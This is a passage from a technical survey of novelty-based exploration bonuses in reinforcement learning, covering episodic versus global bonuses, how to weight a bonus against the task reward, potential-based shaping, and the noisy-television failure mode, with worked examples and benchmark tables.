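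The problem is worse when every episode has a new map. If the bonus counts positions, an agent that has trained on hundreds of maps has been in the top left corner many times, so the bonus there is almost zero, even on a map with its exit in that corner. If the bonus scores whole screens, nearly every screen is new, so the bonus stays high wherever the agent goes. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) describes agents that get trapped around newly generated states. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) found in *RIDE* that earlier bonuses fell short on tasks where an agent rarely sees the same state twice.

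### Three bonuses with an episodic part

The simplest episodic bonus is 1 the first time the agent reaches a state in an episode and 0 on later visits in the same episode. It depends only on N_e(s), the number of visits to state s in the current episode.

NovelD, a method by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), combines this first-visit rule with a global measure. If e(s) is the RND error at state s, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

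r_int = max(e(s′) − α · e(s), 0) if N_e(s′) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns a large bonus for moving from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. The number α sets how much of the old state's error to subtract from the new state's error, and 0.5 worked best in the paper's tests. If the bonus weren't limited to first visits, the agent could step back and forth across the boundary and collect it each time.

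Zhang and colleagues also give an example of why the rise in error can be a better guide than the error itself. A route that stays on fairly familiar ground collects a total RND error of 3.5, while one that enters new territory collects 3.4, so RND rewards staying slightly more. With α = 1, NovelD gives the familiar route 0 and the other 1.9.

First-visit rules break down when no state ever repeats exactly. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, therefore replaced the count with a measure of similarity. Their method, E3B, uses an encoder φ trained with an inverse model, as in ICM, to turn each state into a vector. The bonus is

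r_int = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible. The bonus is large when φ(s) points in a direction that few earlier vectors shared. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent has visited nine states with the vector (1, 0). C then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another state at (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1, a state at (0, 1) gets 1, and a state at (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.36/10 + 0.64/1 ≈ 0.68.

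If every state has its own position in the vector, C holds the visit counts, and the bonus is 1/(λ + earlier visits). E3B updates the previous inverse of C at each step instead of inverting C from scratch, which makes the calculation about three times faster.

In the table below, an agent starts in a hall, walks to a doorway, turns back, returns to the doorway and enters a new room, where it takes one more step. The RND errors are 0.1 in the hall, 0.2 in the doorway and 1.0 at both places in the room, and they stay the same during the episode. For NovelD, α is 0.5. For E3B, λ is 1 and the starting state counts as a visit. The E3B encoder outputs a vector with separate positions for the hall, the doorway and the room. It gives both places in the room the same vector, although their screens differ.

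| Move | RND alone | First visit | NovelD | E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Doorway to hall | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hall to doorway | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Doorway to room | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One step within the room | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent repeats this route until every RND error falls to a hundredth of its old value, the values in the RND and NovelD columns fall by the same factor. The first-visit and E3B columns do not change, provided the encoder stays the same. Under those two bonuses, the agent is therefore still rewarded for crossing the hall and the doorway in every episode.

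With an episodic bonus, however, the value of entering a room depends on whether the agent has already been there in this episode. The current screen may not show this, so the agent needs some memory of the episode. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found that the benefit of E3B and NovelD can depend heavily on the kind of memory network the agent uses.

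### When each kind helps

Early methods for environments whose maps change between episodes treated the episodic count as a minor detail. When Henaff and colleagues removed it from NovelD and two similar methods, all three failed to learn on MiniGrid. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments*, then tested every combination of the global and episodic bonuses used in earlier work. On MiniGrid, episodic bonuses alone matched or beat the best previous methods, while global bonuses alone made hardly any progress. They attribute part of this gap to the global bonuses measuring novelty inaccurately.

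A more direct test uses the same novelty formula and changes only the experience it covers. On 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, E3B did significantly worse when its matrix C included the agent's whole lifetime instead of one episode.

Results on the same tasks also depended on what counted as a state. MiniHack observations include a clock, so no observation repeats within an episode, and ordinary NovelD failed. A version that counted only the agent's position did very well at finding routes but failed every task that involved using objects. A version that counted the game's text messages showed the opposite pattern. E3B received the full observation and did well on both kinds of task.

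Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, varied the number of maps. In their MultiRoom task, the agent must cross several rooms to reach a goal, and touching the lava walls ends the episode. The global bonus was 1/√N, and the episodic bonus was the first-visit rule. Each score is the average reward over five runs, and the last column gives scores for the product of the two bonuses.

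| Task | Maps | What the bonus counts | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Positions | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| MultiRoom | New each time | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
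| KeyRoom | New each time | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom | New each time | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Ten maps were enough to make the global bonus useless when it counted positions. In the Corridors task, the episodic bonus fails instead. Suppose ten corridors lead away from the start, walking down any one takes the whole episode, and only one has a reward at the end. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus, so an agent that settles on one has a one in ten chance of finding the reward. With a global bonus, the bonus for the chosen corridor gradually shrinks, so the agent tries the others.

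The two rows with messages show that a global bonus can work even when the map changes. A message such as "The door opens!" marks progress on every map, so an agent that keeps looking for rare messages learns something it can use on new maps. The same position, however, may mark progress on one map and be a dead end on the next.

The paper turns this into a general rule about the best return the agent could still achieve from each feature that the bonus counts, such as a position or a message. A global bonus can work if that return is similar on every map, but tends to fail if it differs greatly between maps, because the bonus at a position may have faded before the agent encounters the map where that position matters. The rule explains the results in the table well, but applying it in advance requires knowing roughly which states are valuable, which is what the agent is exploring to find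 out.

Tests with camera images showed the same pattern. In Habitat, a simulator of real homes in which each episode takes place in a different building, E3B explored well and RND poorly. The results were reversed on Montezuma's Revenge, which has the same map every time. An episodic bonus can still work on a fixed map, though, since E3B also solved two sparse-reward versions of the Doom maze.

### Multiplying the two signals

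*Never Give Up* introduced an agent that uses both signals. Its episodic part stores an encoding of every state in the current episode and estimates 1/√N_e from the distances to the nearest stored ones. A global factor based on the RND error then scales this up:

r_int = r_episodic · min(max(m, 1), 5)

Here m is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its running average. If the error is two standard deviations above average, the episodic bonus triples. If the error is below average, the formula raises m to 1, so global familiarity can remove the extra reward but not the episodic bonus itself. Because that bonus never fades, the full agent also learns a separate policy that ignores it.

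Badia and colleagues tested a single exploring policy in mazes that changed every episode and had walls that changed colour at every step. With no task reward, the agent learned to follow each branch to its end before backtracking, sometimes for dozens of steps. An agent with RND alone learned to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode, but it did not explore, because the changing colours kept making even the same two neighbouring squares look new.

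Removing the global factor from the single-policy agent lowered its average score on Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000 and on Private Eye from 60,600 to 40,600. On Pitfall, the score rose from 9,400 to 15,200, but this could be chance because there were only three runs and their scores varied very widely. Badia and colleagues suggest that the score rose because the game's on-screen timer distorted RND's novelty estimates and many rooms look alike. The same base agent with RND as its only bonus scored about zero on Pitfall. The full agent, with 32 policies, visited an average of 46 rooms per episode on Pitfall and crossed 14 of them before its first reward.

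On the 16 MiniHack tasks, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu found that multiplying E3B's bonus by either RND's or NovelD's gave a large improvement over E3B alone, while adding a global bonus gave little or no improvement. They explain that the global bonus shrinks, so adding it eventually makes little difference. Suppose two places both have an episodic bonus of 1, and their global bonuses have fallen to 0.02 and 0.01. The sums are almost equal, at 1.02 and 1.01, but the first product is still twice the second.

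In Habitat, the product of E3B and RND did better than RND alone but worse than E3B alone. On Montezuma's Revenge, it nearly matched RND. A product seems a reasonable default when the designer can't predict which kind of bonus will suit the task, but it can do worse than the right single bonus.

Later methods vary the two factors. *Go Beyond Imagination* multiplies a global count bonus by the number of states that a step adds to an episodic memory, including states that a model predicts the agent could reach next. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues, 2024) replaces NovelD's first-visit rule with the square root of twice E3B's bonus, so that the method works in continuous spaces. It scores the whole team's combined observations.

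The newest comparison is less favourable to multiplying bonuses. Joseph and colleagues propose a reward that subtracts what earlier steps on a planned route would already reveal. They also tested E3B's bonus multiplied by the ensemble disagreement used in Plan2Explore. Over their twelve tasks, this product did worse overall than disagreement alone, and E3B alone came last. The product did explore more of the maze with the four-legged robot, and it had the best result of any method on a puzzle with a random distractor, which they could not explain. Their agents learned from imagined routes of about 15 steps, so the episodic memory had little to compare each new state with. The result is therefore better evidence about short planned routes than about the long real episodes for which E3B was designed.

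### Variety within an episode or across training

An episodic bonus rewards an agent for visiting many different states within one episode, but it does not discourage the agent from visiting the same states in every episode. A global bonus shrinks for states the agent visited in earlier episodes, so behaviour changes over the course of training, even if each individual policy is repetitive.

*ELEMENT* shows both effects with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which can walk in any direction from the centre of an open plane. Its reward is a weighted sum:

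r_int = r_episodic + w · r_global

The episodic part for a state is the average entropy of the past episodes that contained it, where entropy measures how spread out an episode's states were. The global part grows with the state's distance from the most similar states in the agent's whole history. Li and colleagues rescale both parts to between 0 and 1, which probably keeps the episodic part from outweighing the global part as it did in the MiniHack sums.

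With only the episodic part, the robot picked one direction and walked far, because turning would have brought it closer to places it had just been. With only the global part, it tried many directions but didn't get far in any of them. With both parts and w = 0.5, it walked a long way in one direction and switched to others later in training, so the combined paths looked like a firework. Raising w made the robot try more directions but walk shorter paths.

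Most of those directions appeared at different stages of training. The policy saved at the first checkpoint produced nearly identical episodes, and later policies moved away from the routes of earlier ones. Keeping only the final policy would therefore lose much of the variety.

Li and colleagues kept all the saved policies, used them to collect a million steps of data, and trained new agents on that data without further exploration. On a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches an agent trained directly on the task, the data from *ELEMENT* gave the best average score in four of five environments. The clearest gain was on a simulated humanoid, where agents scored 0.373 with data from *ELEMENT* and 0.256 with data from RND. On Ant, the score was only 0.142, barely above the next best method's 0.137, so data from walking in many directions did little to help agents learn the actual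 task.

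## How much should novelty count against the task reward?

The novelty bonus has no noticeable effect if its weight β is too small, but if β is too large, the agent can earn more by looking for novelty than by doing the task.

### When novelty outweighs the task

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It could instead stay away from the goal and collect a bonus of 0.1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so staying away is worth

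β × 0.1 × 100 = 10β

The goal is worth 1, so staying away is better once β exceeds 0.1. This threshold also depends on the discount factor and the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the lasting bonus is worth ten times as much, and the threshold drops to 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 50 steps away, discounting cuts the goal's value to 0.61 and the threshold to about 0.06, assuming the agent earns no bonus on the route.

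A count bonus of 1/√N fades, which changes the result. If we treat it as constant over the horizon, staying away is worth 100β/√N. That is less than 1 when

N > (100β)²

The goal becomes the better choice again after 100 visits for β = 0.1, 2,500 for β = 0.5 and 10,000 for β = 1. These counts apply to each unfamiliar place separately, so with β = 0.1 and 1,000 such places, the agent may make 100,000 visits before the goal beats all of them. The approximation somewhat overestimates these counts because the bonus keeps shrinking while the agent stays. An agent whose value estimates allowed for this would need only about 40 visits per place at β = 0.1.

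Episodic bonuses never fade like this, and neither do prediction errors on random events. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small grid world with this problem. A square at the top gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there. In a corridor at the bottom, coloured dots moved to random positions at the start of each episode, so they kept producing an RND bonus. The agent with the bonus was distracted by the dots and earned less task reward than one trained on the task reward alone.

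### Why published weights cannot be compared

The weight on a novelty bonus is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the bonus. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tuned four bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge with the same learning algorithm. The best weight was 0.1 for PixelCNN pseudo-counts, 0.005 for ICM, 0.0005 for CTS pseudo-counts and 0.00005 for RND. The largest is 2,000 times the smallest. Even for the two pseudo-count bonuses, which use the same formula with different density models, the best weights differ by a factor of 200.

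The same bonus can also need very different weights in different programs. Malegaonkar and colleagues collected published settings and found that E3B's weight was 1 on MiniHack, where the code divides the bonus by its running standard deviation, and 0.000003 on Doom, where it does not. NovelD's weight was 0.1 on MiniGrid and 100 on the dungeon game NetHack.

It is fairer to compare the weighted bonuses that the agent receives than the weights alone. Malegaonkar and colleagues gave E3B and NovelD the same weight, 0.03, but on one task the agent received about ten times as much from E3B, an average of 0.0207 per step compared with 0.0020 from NovelD.

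### Do gains on one game carry over to others?

Researchers usually tune a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, so Taïga and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to other games. They added each bonus to Rainbow, an agent that learns action values and most often replays the past steps it predicted worst. They trained each resulting agent on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames per game.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far above epsilon-greedy. On the other six games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard because of sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where epsilon-greedy clearly beat them. Over all 60 games, each bonus helped on a few and hurt by about as much on others. Only NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus, improved significantly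 on epsilon-greedy.

The scores below are from 50 million frames into training, for games with large differences.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 |
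| Elevator Action | 55,982 | 66,996 | 0 |

Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and CTS on five easier games, and the benefit was still limited to a few games, so tuning on an unusual game doesn't explain the pattern. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

They suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. Once the agent finds a rare and important step, it can replay that step many times, so it has less need of a reward for returning to it. Their RND agent also lacked the separate value estimates and other additions in Burda and colleagues' system, which trained on about ten times as many frames. The study therefore tests the bonuses themselves, and some of the earlier progress probably came from other parts of the agent.

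Chen and colleagues found much the same with PPO on 61 Atari games. They estimated that a run with RND, using one weight for every game, had a 0.49 probability of beating a run with the task reward alone, averaged over the games (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52).

A rival method makes agents explore without measuring novelty at all. In Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the extra reward is

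r_random = φ(s) · z

where φ(s) is a vector of features of the state and z is a random vector that the system draws afresh for each episode. Suppose φ is (1, 0) in a kitchen and (0, 1) in a cellar. With z = (0.6, −0.8), the agent earns 0.6 in the kitchen and loses 0.8 in the cellar. If the next z is (−0.6, 0.8), the cellar becomes the attractive room. The policy also receives z as an input, so it can learn a different route for each random reward.

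Over 57 Atari games, this method was more likely than not to beat PPO, NoisyNets and RND, with the confidence interval for each probability entirely above 0.5. It was also more likely than not to beat PPO and RND on nine simulated robot tasks, though its average score matched RND's. It did not help on Montezuma's Revenge, even with 200 million frames. The random reward needs a weight too, and the reward never fades, so it can also change which policy is best. Mahankali and colleagues expect this effect to be mild late in training, because the task reward stays the same while the random rewards keep changing.

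### One bonus, four task rewards

Averages over many games don't show which property of a task makes a bonus helpful or harmful. Malegaonkar and colleagues isolated one such property by changing only a task's reward. In their MysteryPath task, the agent sees its own position and a goal on a grid, but has to find an invisible path between them. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent can succeed if it remembers which squares were safe.

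They trained agents with PPO for 20 million steps, with ten runs per setting and a weight of 0.03. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over five kinds of memory network.

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for reaching the goal | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Progress: 0.1 for each step forward along the path | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
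| Distractor: 1 for the goal and a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Penalty: 1 for the goal and a small cost for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The sparse-reward averages combine very different results. E3B raised success from 0.17 to 0.63 for GatedDeltaNet, one of the newer memory networks, but only from 0.14 to 0.18 for the GRU, an older design. For an agent with no memory, it lowered success from 0.06 to almost zero. Such an agent can't remember which squares were safe, even if it visits more of them.

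#### How the weight was chosen

The weight of 0.03 came from a sweep with E3B and the sparse reward. At weights of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, success was 0.30, 0.37 and 0.475 for a network called RetNet; 0.225, 0.28 and 0.29 for GatedDeltaNet; and 0.175, 0.12 and 0.13 for the GRU. Each figure is an average over five or six combinations of other settings. A larger bonus did not make up for the GRU's weak memory. NovelD used the same weight without a sweep of its own.

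Malegaonkar and colleagues then raised the weight from 0.03 to 0.1 for the two networks that had responded most to the bonus. Success fell to zero for both, compared with about 0.22 and 0.23 at the same point in training with a weight of 0.03. They ran each network only once at the higher weight and stopped after 5 million steps. The drop is three to four times the standard deviation between runs at 0.03, so it is probably real, but it is unclear from such short runs whether the agents would have recovered later.

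At a weight of 0.03 and this task's discount factor of 0.995, an agent that received E3B's average bonus at every step of a 128-step episode would collect a discounted total of about 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal. At a weight of 0.1, the same raw bonus would come to 6.5. By this rough threshold calculation, the bonus may already outweigh the goal at 0.03, yet E3B more than doubled average success at that weight. Agents trained on the task reward alone rarely learned the path, so a distorted reward that got them to explore did better. Crossing the threshold changes which behaviour is best in principle, but an agent may be far from the best behaviour under either reward.

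#### When the task reward already teaches the right thing

With the progress reward, which directly signals which steps are worth remembering, E3B lowered average success from 0.486 to 0.386, and success fell for four of the five memory networks. NovelD raised the average slightly, to 0.512. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and timing of the bonuses. E3B adds a sizeable reward at every step, which interferes with the frequent task reward, while NovelD adds a much smaller one and only on first visits.

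The distractor reward is just as frequent, but it gives no information about the path. The agent receives 0.1/128, or about 0.0008, each time it re-enters a known square. Collecting this forever would be worth 0.0008/(1 − 0.995), or about 0.16, well below the 1 for reaching the goal. The best policy is therefore the same as with the sparse reward, but success without a bonus dropped from 0.16 to 0.04. The result shows that an extra reward can badly hurt learning while staying far below the threshold, although this one isn't a novelty bonus. Adding E3B restored success to the sparse-task level.

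So whether an agent needs a bonus depends more on whether it can learn what it has to learn from the task reward than on how often that reward arrives.

#### When exploring costs something

With the penalty, each step off the path reduces the reward by 1/128. An agent that knows the path never steps off it, so again the best policy does not change. Without a bonus, every agent learned to avoid falling, stayed on squares it knew to be safe until time ran out, and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. The agents' actions were still highly random, but only among safe squares.

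Both bonuses fixed this. Malegaonkar and colleagues list the first success for some runs, and in those it came within 10,000 steps. NovelD's average bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty, while E3B's was 2.6 times, so they conclude that a bonus does not have to exceed the penalty. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that both bonuses work. NovelD rewards only first visits, so its bonus on a new square may be much larger than its average over all steps, and may well exceed the penalty.

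A similar penalty did not cause a collapse in a second task, MemoryS13, where the agent must remember an object and choose the matching one at a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a state where the agent can wait without a penalty, but their appendix describes an action with no penalty that lets it wait. A more important reason may be that guessing at the junction succeeds half the time, so agents keep receiving the task reward while they learn.

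These results all come from small grid worlds and one learning algorithm. The exact weight of 0.03 won't transfer to other tasks, but the best weight tested was within a factor of about three of total failure, which is a good reason to test both larger and smaller weights.

### Ways to set the weight or avoid the trade-off

Researchers have tried to make the bonus's weight easier to choose, change it during training, or design the bonus so that its weight matters less. The table shows whether the best policy for the task remains the best policy for the agent.

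| Method | Does the best task policy stay best? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the bonus | No | Can cancel the bonus's natural fading |
| Reduce β on a schedule | Yes, once β reaches zero | The schedule may end before the agent finds a reward |
| EIPO | Yes in the exact problem; no guarantee in practice | Two policies and several approximations |
| Choose among bonuses automatically | Only while the choice is "no bonus" | Cannot rank the bonuses until one leads to task reward |
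| Keep separate values for each reward | Only if the final policy uses the best task values alone | Still needs a rule for combining them during training |
| Train a separate exploring policy | Yes, for the task policy | The task policy learns from another policy's data |
| Potential-based shaping | Yes | A potential of the state alone cannot express novelty |
| BAMDP shaping | Nearly, late in training, for a bounded potential that never falls | Somebody has to design the potential |

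### Normalisation and schedules

Normalising the bonus by its running standard deviation, as RND does, can stop it from fading. If all the raw bonuses fall to a tenth of their old size and the standard deviation falls with them, the normalised bonuses stay the same, so the goal doesn't become the better choice again, as it would have if the bonuses had faded. The size of this effect depends on how quickly old values lose their weight in the running estimate.

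The task reward can also be rescaled. When Chen and colleagues normalised it with a running mean and standard deviation, RND did slightly better relative to PPO, especially on games where it had been worse.

A schedule reduces the weight directly. In Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the weight at step t is

β_t = β₀(1 − κ)^t

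where β₀ is the starting weight and κ is the decay rate. With κ = 0.00001, the weight halves about every 69,000 steps. If the agent first finds the task reward after 700,000 steps, the weight has already fallen to about a thousandth of its starting value, and the bonus has probably been useless for some time.

Chen and colleagues got better results by reducing the novelty weight linearly than by keeping it fixed. But the best timing varied between games. In Carnival, for example, their own method increased the emphasis on novelty near the end of training, and the score jumped at the same time.

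### EIPO

That method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), states the designer's aim as a constraint. Let J_ext(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and J_total(π) its expected return with the bonus included. EIPO tries to solve

maximise J_total(π), subject to J_ext(π) = the highest possible task return

If several policies do the task equally well, the solution is the one that collects the most novelty. A policy can't give up any task reward for novelty.

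Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. The first policy, the mixed one, learns from the reward

(1 + α) · r_ext + β · r_int

When α = 0, this is the ordinary total reward. When α = 4, the bonus counts for a fifth as much relative to the task. EIPO adjusts α during training:

new α = α − η · [task return of the mixed policy − task return of the task-only policy]

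where η is a step size. If the returns are 12 and 10 and η is 0.1, α falls by 0.2 and novelty counts for more, since exploring seems to be paying off. If the returns are the other way round, α rises by 0.2.

On the 61 Atari games, EIPO with the RND bonus had a 0.65 probability of beating PPO with the task reward alone, and a 0.59 probability of beating RND with a declining weight. On the games where RND beats plain PPO, EIPO did about as well as RND, so it didn't give up the benefit on hard games to do better on easy ones.

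Chen and colleagues also tuned RND's weight separately for a few games, and no setting worked on all of them. Making the weighted bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved RND on James Bond but harmed it on Yars' Revenge. EIPO beat these tuned versions too, which suggests that changing the balance during training helps beyond finding a good average.

To save data, each policy also learns from steps that the other one took. This works only if the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far apart they can move. Because of this approximation and imperfect training of the task-only policy, the guarantee for the exact problem doesn't hold for the practical algorithm. The algorithm also has two settings of its own, the starting value of α and the step size. The gains were less consistent with ICM than with RND under the same settings.

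### Choosing among bonuses automatically

Yuan and colleagues consider EIPO too complicated to implement. Their method, AIRS, instead treats the choice of bonus as a series of bets. One of the options is no bonus at all. Before each update, the system picks the bonus I with the highest value of

Q(I) + c · √(log t / n(I))

Here Q(I) is the average task return that the value network estimated after recent uses of bonus I, n(I) is the number of times AIRS has used that bonus, t is the number of updates so far, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for bonuses that AIRS has rarely used, which encourages AIRS to try them, much as a count bonus encourages an agent to visit states it has rarely seen.

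In three MiniGrid tasks, AIRS chose between no bonus and RE3, which rewards states that lie far from other states in a random feature space. It learned faster and scored higher than agents that always or never used RE3. But AIRS bases its choice on estimates of the task return. Until the agent earns some task reward, these estimates are the same for every option, so AIRS can do little more than try the options in turn. It is therefore most useful for keeping the bonus from distracting an agent that has already started to succeed.

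### Separate objectives and separate policies

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* treats the task reward and novelty as separate objectives and combines them when the agent chooses an action, so the designer can change their balance during training. Separate value estimates don't remove the trade-off on their own. RND has two but adds them together, so its policy still maximises a weighted sum. Dropping the novelty estimate at the end doesn't remove the trade-off either if the task estimate predicts the task return of the mixed policy instead of the best task policy.

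Training two policies separates exploration from the task more cleanly. One seeks novelty and collects data, and the other learns from that data using only the task reward. The bonus then doesn't affect the task policy's objective, whatever its weight. *Never Give Up* includes a policy that ignores the bonus, and a method called Exploration-Distillation applies a similar separation to language models.

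It is hard to train a task policy on data from a separate exploring policy, which may cross a room in many strange ways and never take the short route that the task policy needs to evaluate. Keeping the two policies similar makes the data more useful but restricts exploration. Chen and colleagues tested a version with this restriction. On the games where RND beats plain PPO, it averaged only 1.54 times PPO's score, while ordinary RND averaged 385 times. The 385 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 86 to 757, presumably because PPO scores close to zero on some of these games.

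### Potential-based shaping

Some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged at any weight. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 0 in a hall and 1 in a study, and γ = 0.99. Entering the study earns 0.99. Going back to the hall earns −1, which discounting reduces to −0.99, so the round trip earns nothing. Over any route, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel in the same way and leave only the starting potential, which no policy can change, and a final term. That final term vanishes over an endless run, or if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

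Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this form always preserves the best policies. Multiplying Φ by a weight gives another potential, so the size of the weight affects only how quickly the agent learns. NovelD also uses a difference, between two RND errors, but it sets negative differences to zero, which removes the terms that would cancel the agent's earlier gains. NovelD therefore lacks the guarantee, and E3B lacks it too.

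Classic shaping cannot reward novelty as such, because Φ depends on the state alone, whereas novelty depends on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, extend the theory by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history h:

F = γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

The name comes from the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which counts everything the agent has observed as part of its state.

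One proof concerns meta-learning, in which an outer system searches for a good learning algorithm. It shows that rewarding the change in a potential of the history never alters which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this for every problem. In a test with two slot machines and ten pulls, the potential was the number of pulls on whichever machine had first paid out. With this potential, the outer system found the best strategy sooner. When it used the same number directly as a bonus, it settled on an agent that kept playing the first machine to pay out, even if that machine was the worse one.

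The second result applies to an ordinary agent if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. As the potential approaches its limit, it has less room to rise, so the advantage it can give one policy over another shrinks. Eventually, the policy that is best with the extra reward is within any chosen tolerance of the best task policy.

Suppose there are 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and k levers tried, the bonus is 0.9(k + 1) − k for pulling a new lever and 0.9k − k for pulling an old one. The bonus for a new lever is therefore always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every pull, so it no longer favours any lever. Lidayan and colleagues ran this task and found that the agent tried more levers than one without a bonus, then settled on the rewarding lever. An agent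 given a bonus for varying its last ten pulls kept switching away from that lever.

They also tested Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley.

- A reward for the car's distance from the bottom taught it to avoid the goal, so that it could keep collecting the reward.
- Using that distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back.
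- Using the greatest distance so far as the potential helped the car reach the goal sooner, without the side effect.

Common bonuses need some redesign to fit this form. The running total of a 1/√N bonus can't serve as the potential because it grows without limit, but the number of distinct states visited can. For curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues suggest combining an ordinary potential, based on the prediction error of a fixed model, with the best accuracy that the learning model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. Watching random events could raise that accuracy only by a limited amount.

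A history potential can also give an agent a reason to end episodes early, if it is able to. Once the potential has settled at a value c, it adds −(1 − γ)c to the reward at every step. This acts like the offset in an energy bonus if the learning algorithm cuts off the return at the end of an episode.

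## How do novelty rewards fail?

A novelty reward can fail in three ways. The estimator, meaning the model that computes the bonus, may score new things as familiar or familiar things as new. The objective may be wrong, so that even with a perfect estimator, the agent would earn the most through unwanted behaviour. Or the learning algorithm may fail to find the behaviour that earns the most bonus. A better model of the agent's experience can fix only the first of these problems.

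Earlier sections described several of those, such as energy-based models that give low energy to inputs they have never seen, and RND predictors that, as Pecháč and colleagues note, adapt so well that the bonus disappears. A weight β large enough to distract the agent from its task is a failure of the objective, as are several others in this table.

| Failure | Where the fault lies | Best reply so far |
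|---|---|---|
| Watching random events | Mostly the objective | Reward learning progress or information gain |
| Losing the way back to promising places | Learning algorithm | Store those places and return before exploring |
| Learning from a bonus that keeps changing | Learning algorithm | Fixed features and more experience per update |
| Using up limited resources | Objective and learning algorithm | Multiply the bonus by what is left |
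| Seeking danger | Objective | Penalise harm, which can also stop exploration |
| Skipping an informative action | Objective | Information gain, under certain conditions |

### The noisy television

A forward model cannot predict a random event, however long it trains. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected bonus would equal the entropy of the event, so an agent rewarded for surprise seeks out the most random event it can find. A television that jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels gives 5 bits of surprise per button press. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever gives a discounted return of 500 bits, far more than the surprise of opening a door once.

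They saw no sign of this in their experiments on games, so they tested for it by adding a television to their nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Curious agents then learned to reach the goal far more slowly, whether the forward model used random features or inverse-model features. Some reached the goal consistently after long training.

The noisy-television problem can arise even when nobody has added a television to the environment. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in computer-generated 3D mazes using the standard set of actions, which includes firing a gun. The ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways its model could not predict. The table shows how much of the maze agents covered without a task reward, averaged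 over 30 runs. The score is proportional to the number of map squares visited in an episode.

| Agent | Firing allowed | Firing removed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
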